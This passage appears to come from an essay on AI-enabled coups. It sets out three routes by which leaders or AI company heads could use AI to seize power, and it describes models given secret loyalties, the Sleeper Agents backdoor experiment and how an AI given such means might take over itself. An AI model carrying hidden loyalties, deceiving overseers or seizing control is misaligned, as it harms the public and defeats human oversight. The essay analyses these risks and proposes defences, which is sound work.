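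Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could help someone seize power:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly put the leader's orders first. Military rivalry might push governments to adopt such systems before they had proper safeguards.
- The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him, while they appeared to serve their users and obey the law. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors, until some of them were running weapons or government departments.
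- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. They could gain power in this way until nobody was able to stop them.

The leader of a successful coup would also be harder to remove, because a ruler with an AI workforce could ignore strikes and eventually do without even the coup's supporters.

In Sturgeon's story, Conant uses a power plant to make the president obey him. This is a crude version of the third route, though Conant still needs gunmen and pilots.

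An experiment with hidden habits suggests that a model's secret loyalty could survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit. The researchers knew what triggered it because they had put it there, but an outside inspector looking for an executive's hidden instructions wouldn't know the trigger.

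### How likely is such a coup?

No government could replace its whole army with machines today, and a plotter with brilliant plans and hacking tools would still need some way to use force. This makes the danger less immediate, particularly from the first route. It does little to reduce the longer-term danger, because the paper is about AI more capable than people at most kinds of work.

A better reason for doubt is that several companies have models of similar ability, so anyone who used one for a coup might face opponents with a model nearly as good. This protection would weaken if one company pulled far ahead. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes such a lead easier to imagine, but if every leading company sped up by a similar amount, none would pull far ahead.

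Conspiracies also tend to leak. Today, an executive who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would need help from engineers, and any of them could go to a journalist or the police. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI removes this check too, because the more of a company's research AI does, the fewer people have to know about the plot.

A person's plot to seize a country using AI could itself lead to an AI takeover. This matters because some people might accept the risk of a human dictator to avoid such a takeover, since a dictator would at least have human values. The plotter would have to trust AI systems with the means of seizing the country, and couldn't easily have people supervise them, because the point of using AI is to avoid depending on people. If the systems had aims of their own, they would have a very good opportunity to act on them. If they took the country and then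 handed it over to him, that would be good evidence that someone had found a way to make AI follow instructions.

### Why perfect obedience isn't enough

Making an AI system more obedient gives more power to whoever commands it. It doesn't settle who should be in command, or which orders the system should refuse. The Neoterics obey every order, including the one for a shield that Kidder types in a panic.

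The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals with this problem by asking for less than complete obedience. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such attempts have always needed. Claude may decline to take part, but it isn't supposed to deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it.

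This would restore only part of the check that AI threatens to remove. A model may misjudge whether an order is legitimate, especially if the person giving it lies about what the work is for. And a company head planning a coup could train a private version of the model without the rule.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose checks that don't rely on the model's judgement. Inspectors would check models for hidden loyalties, AI companies would give several independent parties access to their strongest systems, and governments would buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. A plotter would then have to corrupt several systems and get past people with comparable AI.

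Some of these measures conflict with the best defences against a keeper like Cameron. To stop a devoted employee from smuggling a model out, a company would give as few people as possible access to its weights, but that leaves those few with more power. Giving more people access makes a coup harder but makes it more likely that one of them will steal the model, as Cameron stole the Thronglets from Tuckersoft. Companies can reduce the conflict by letting outsiders use and test a model without letting them copy it. Whoever holds the weights could still retrain the model in private, so those outsiders would have to monitor the training as well.
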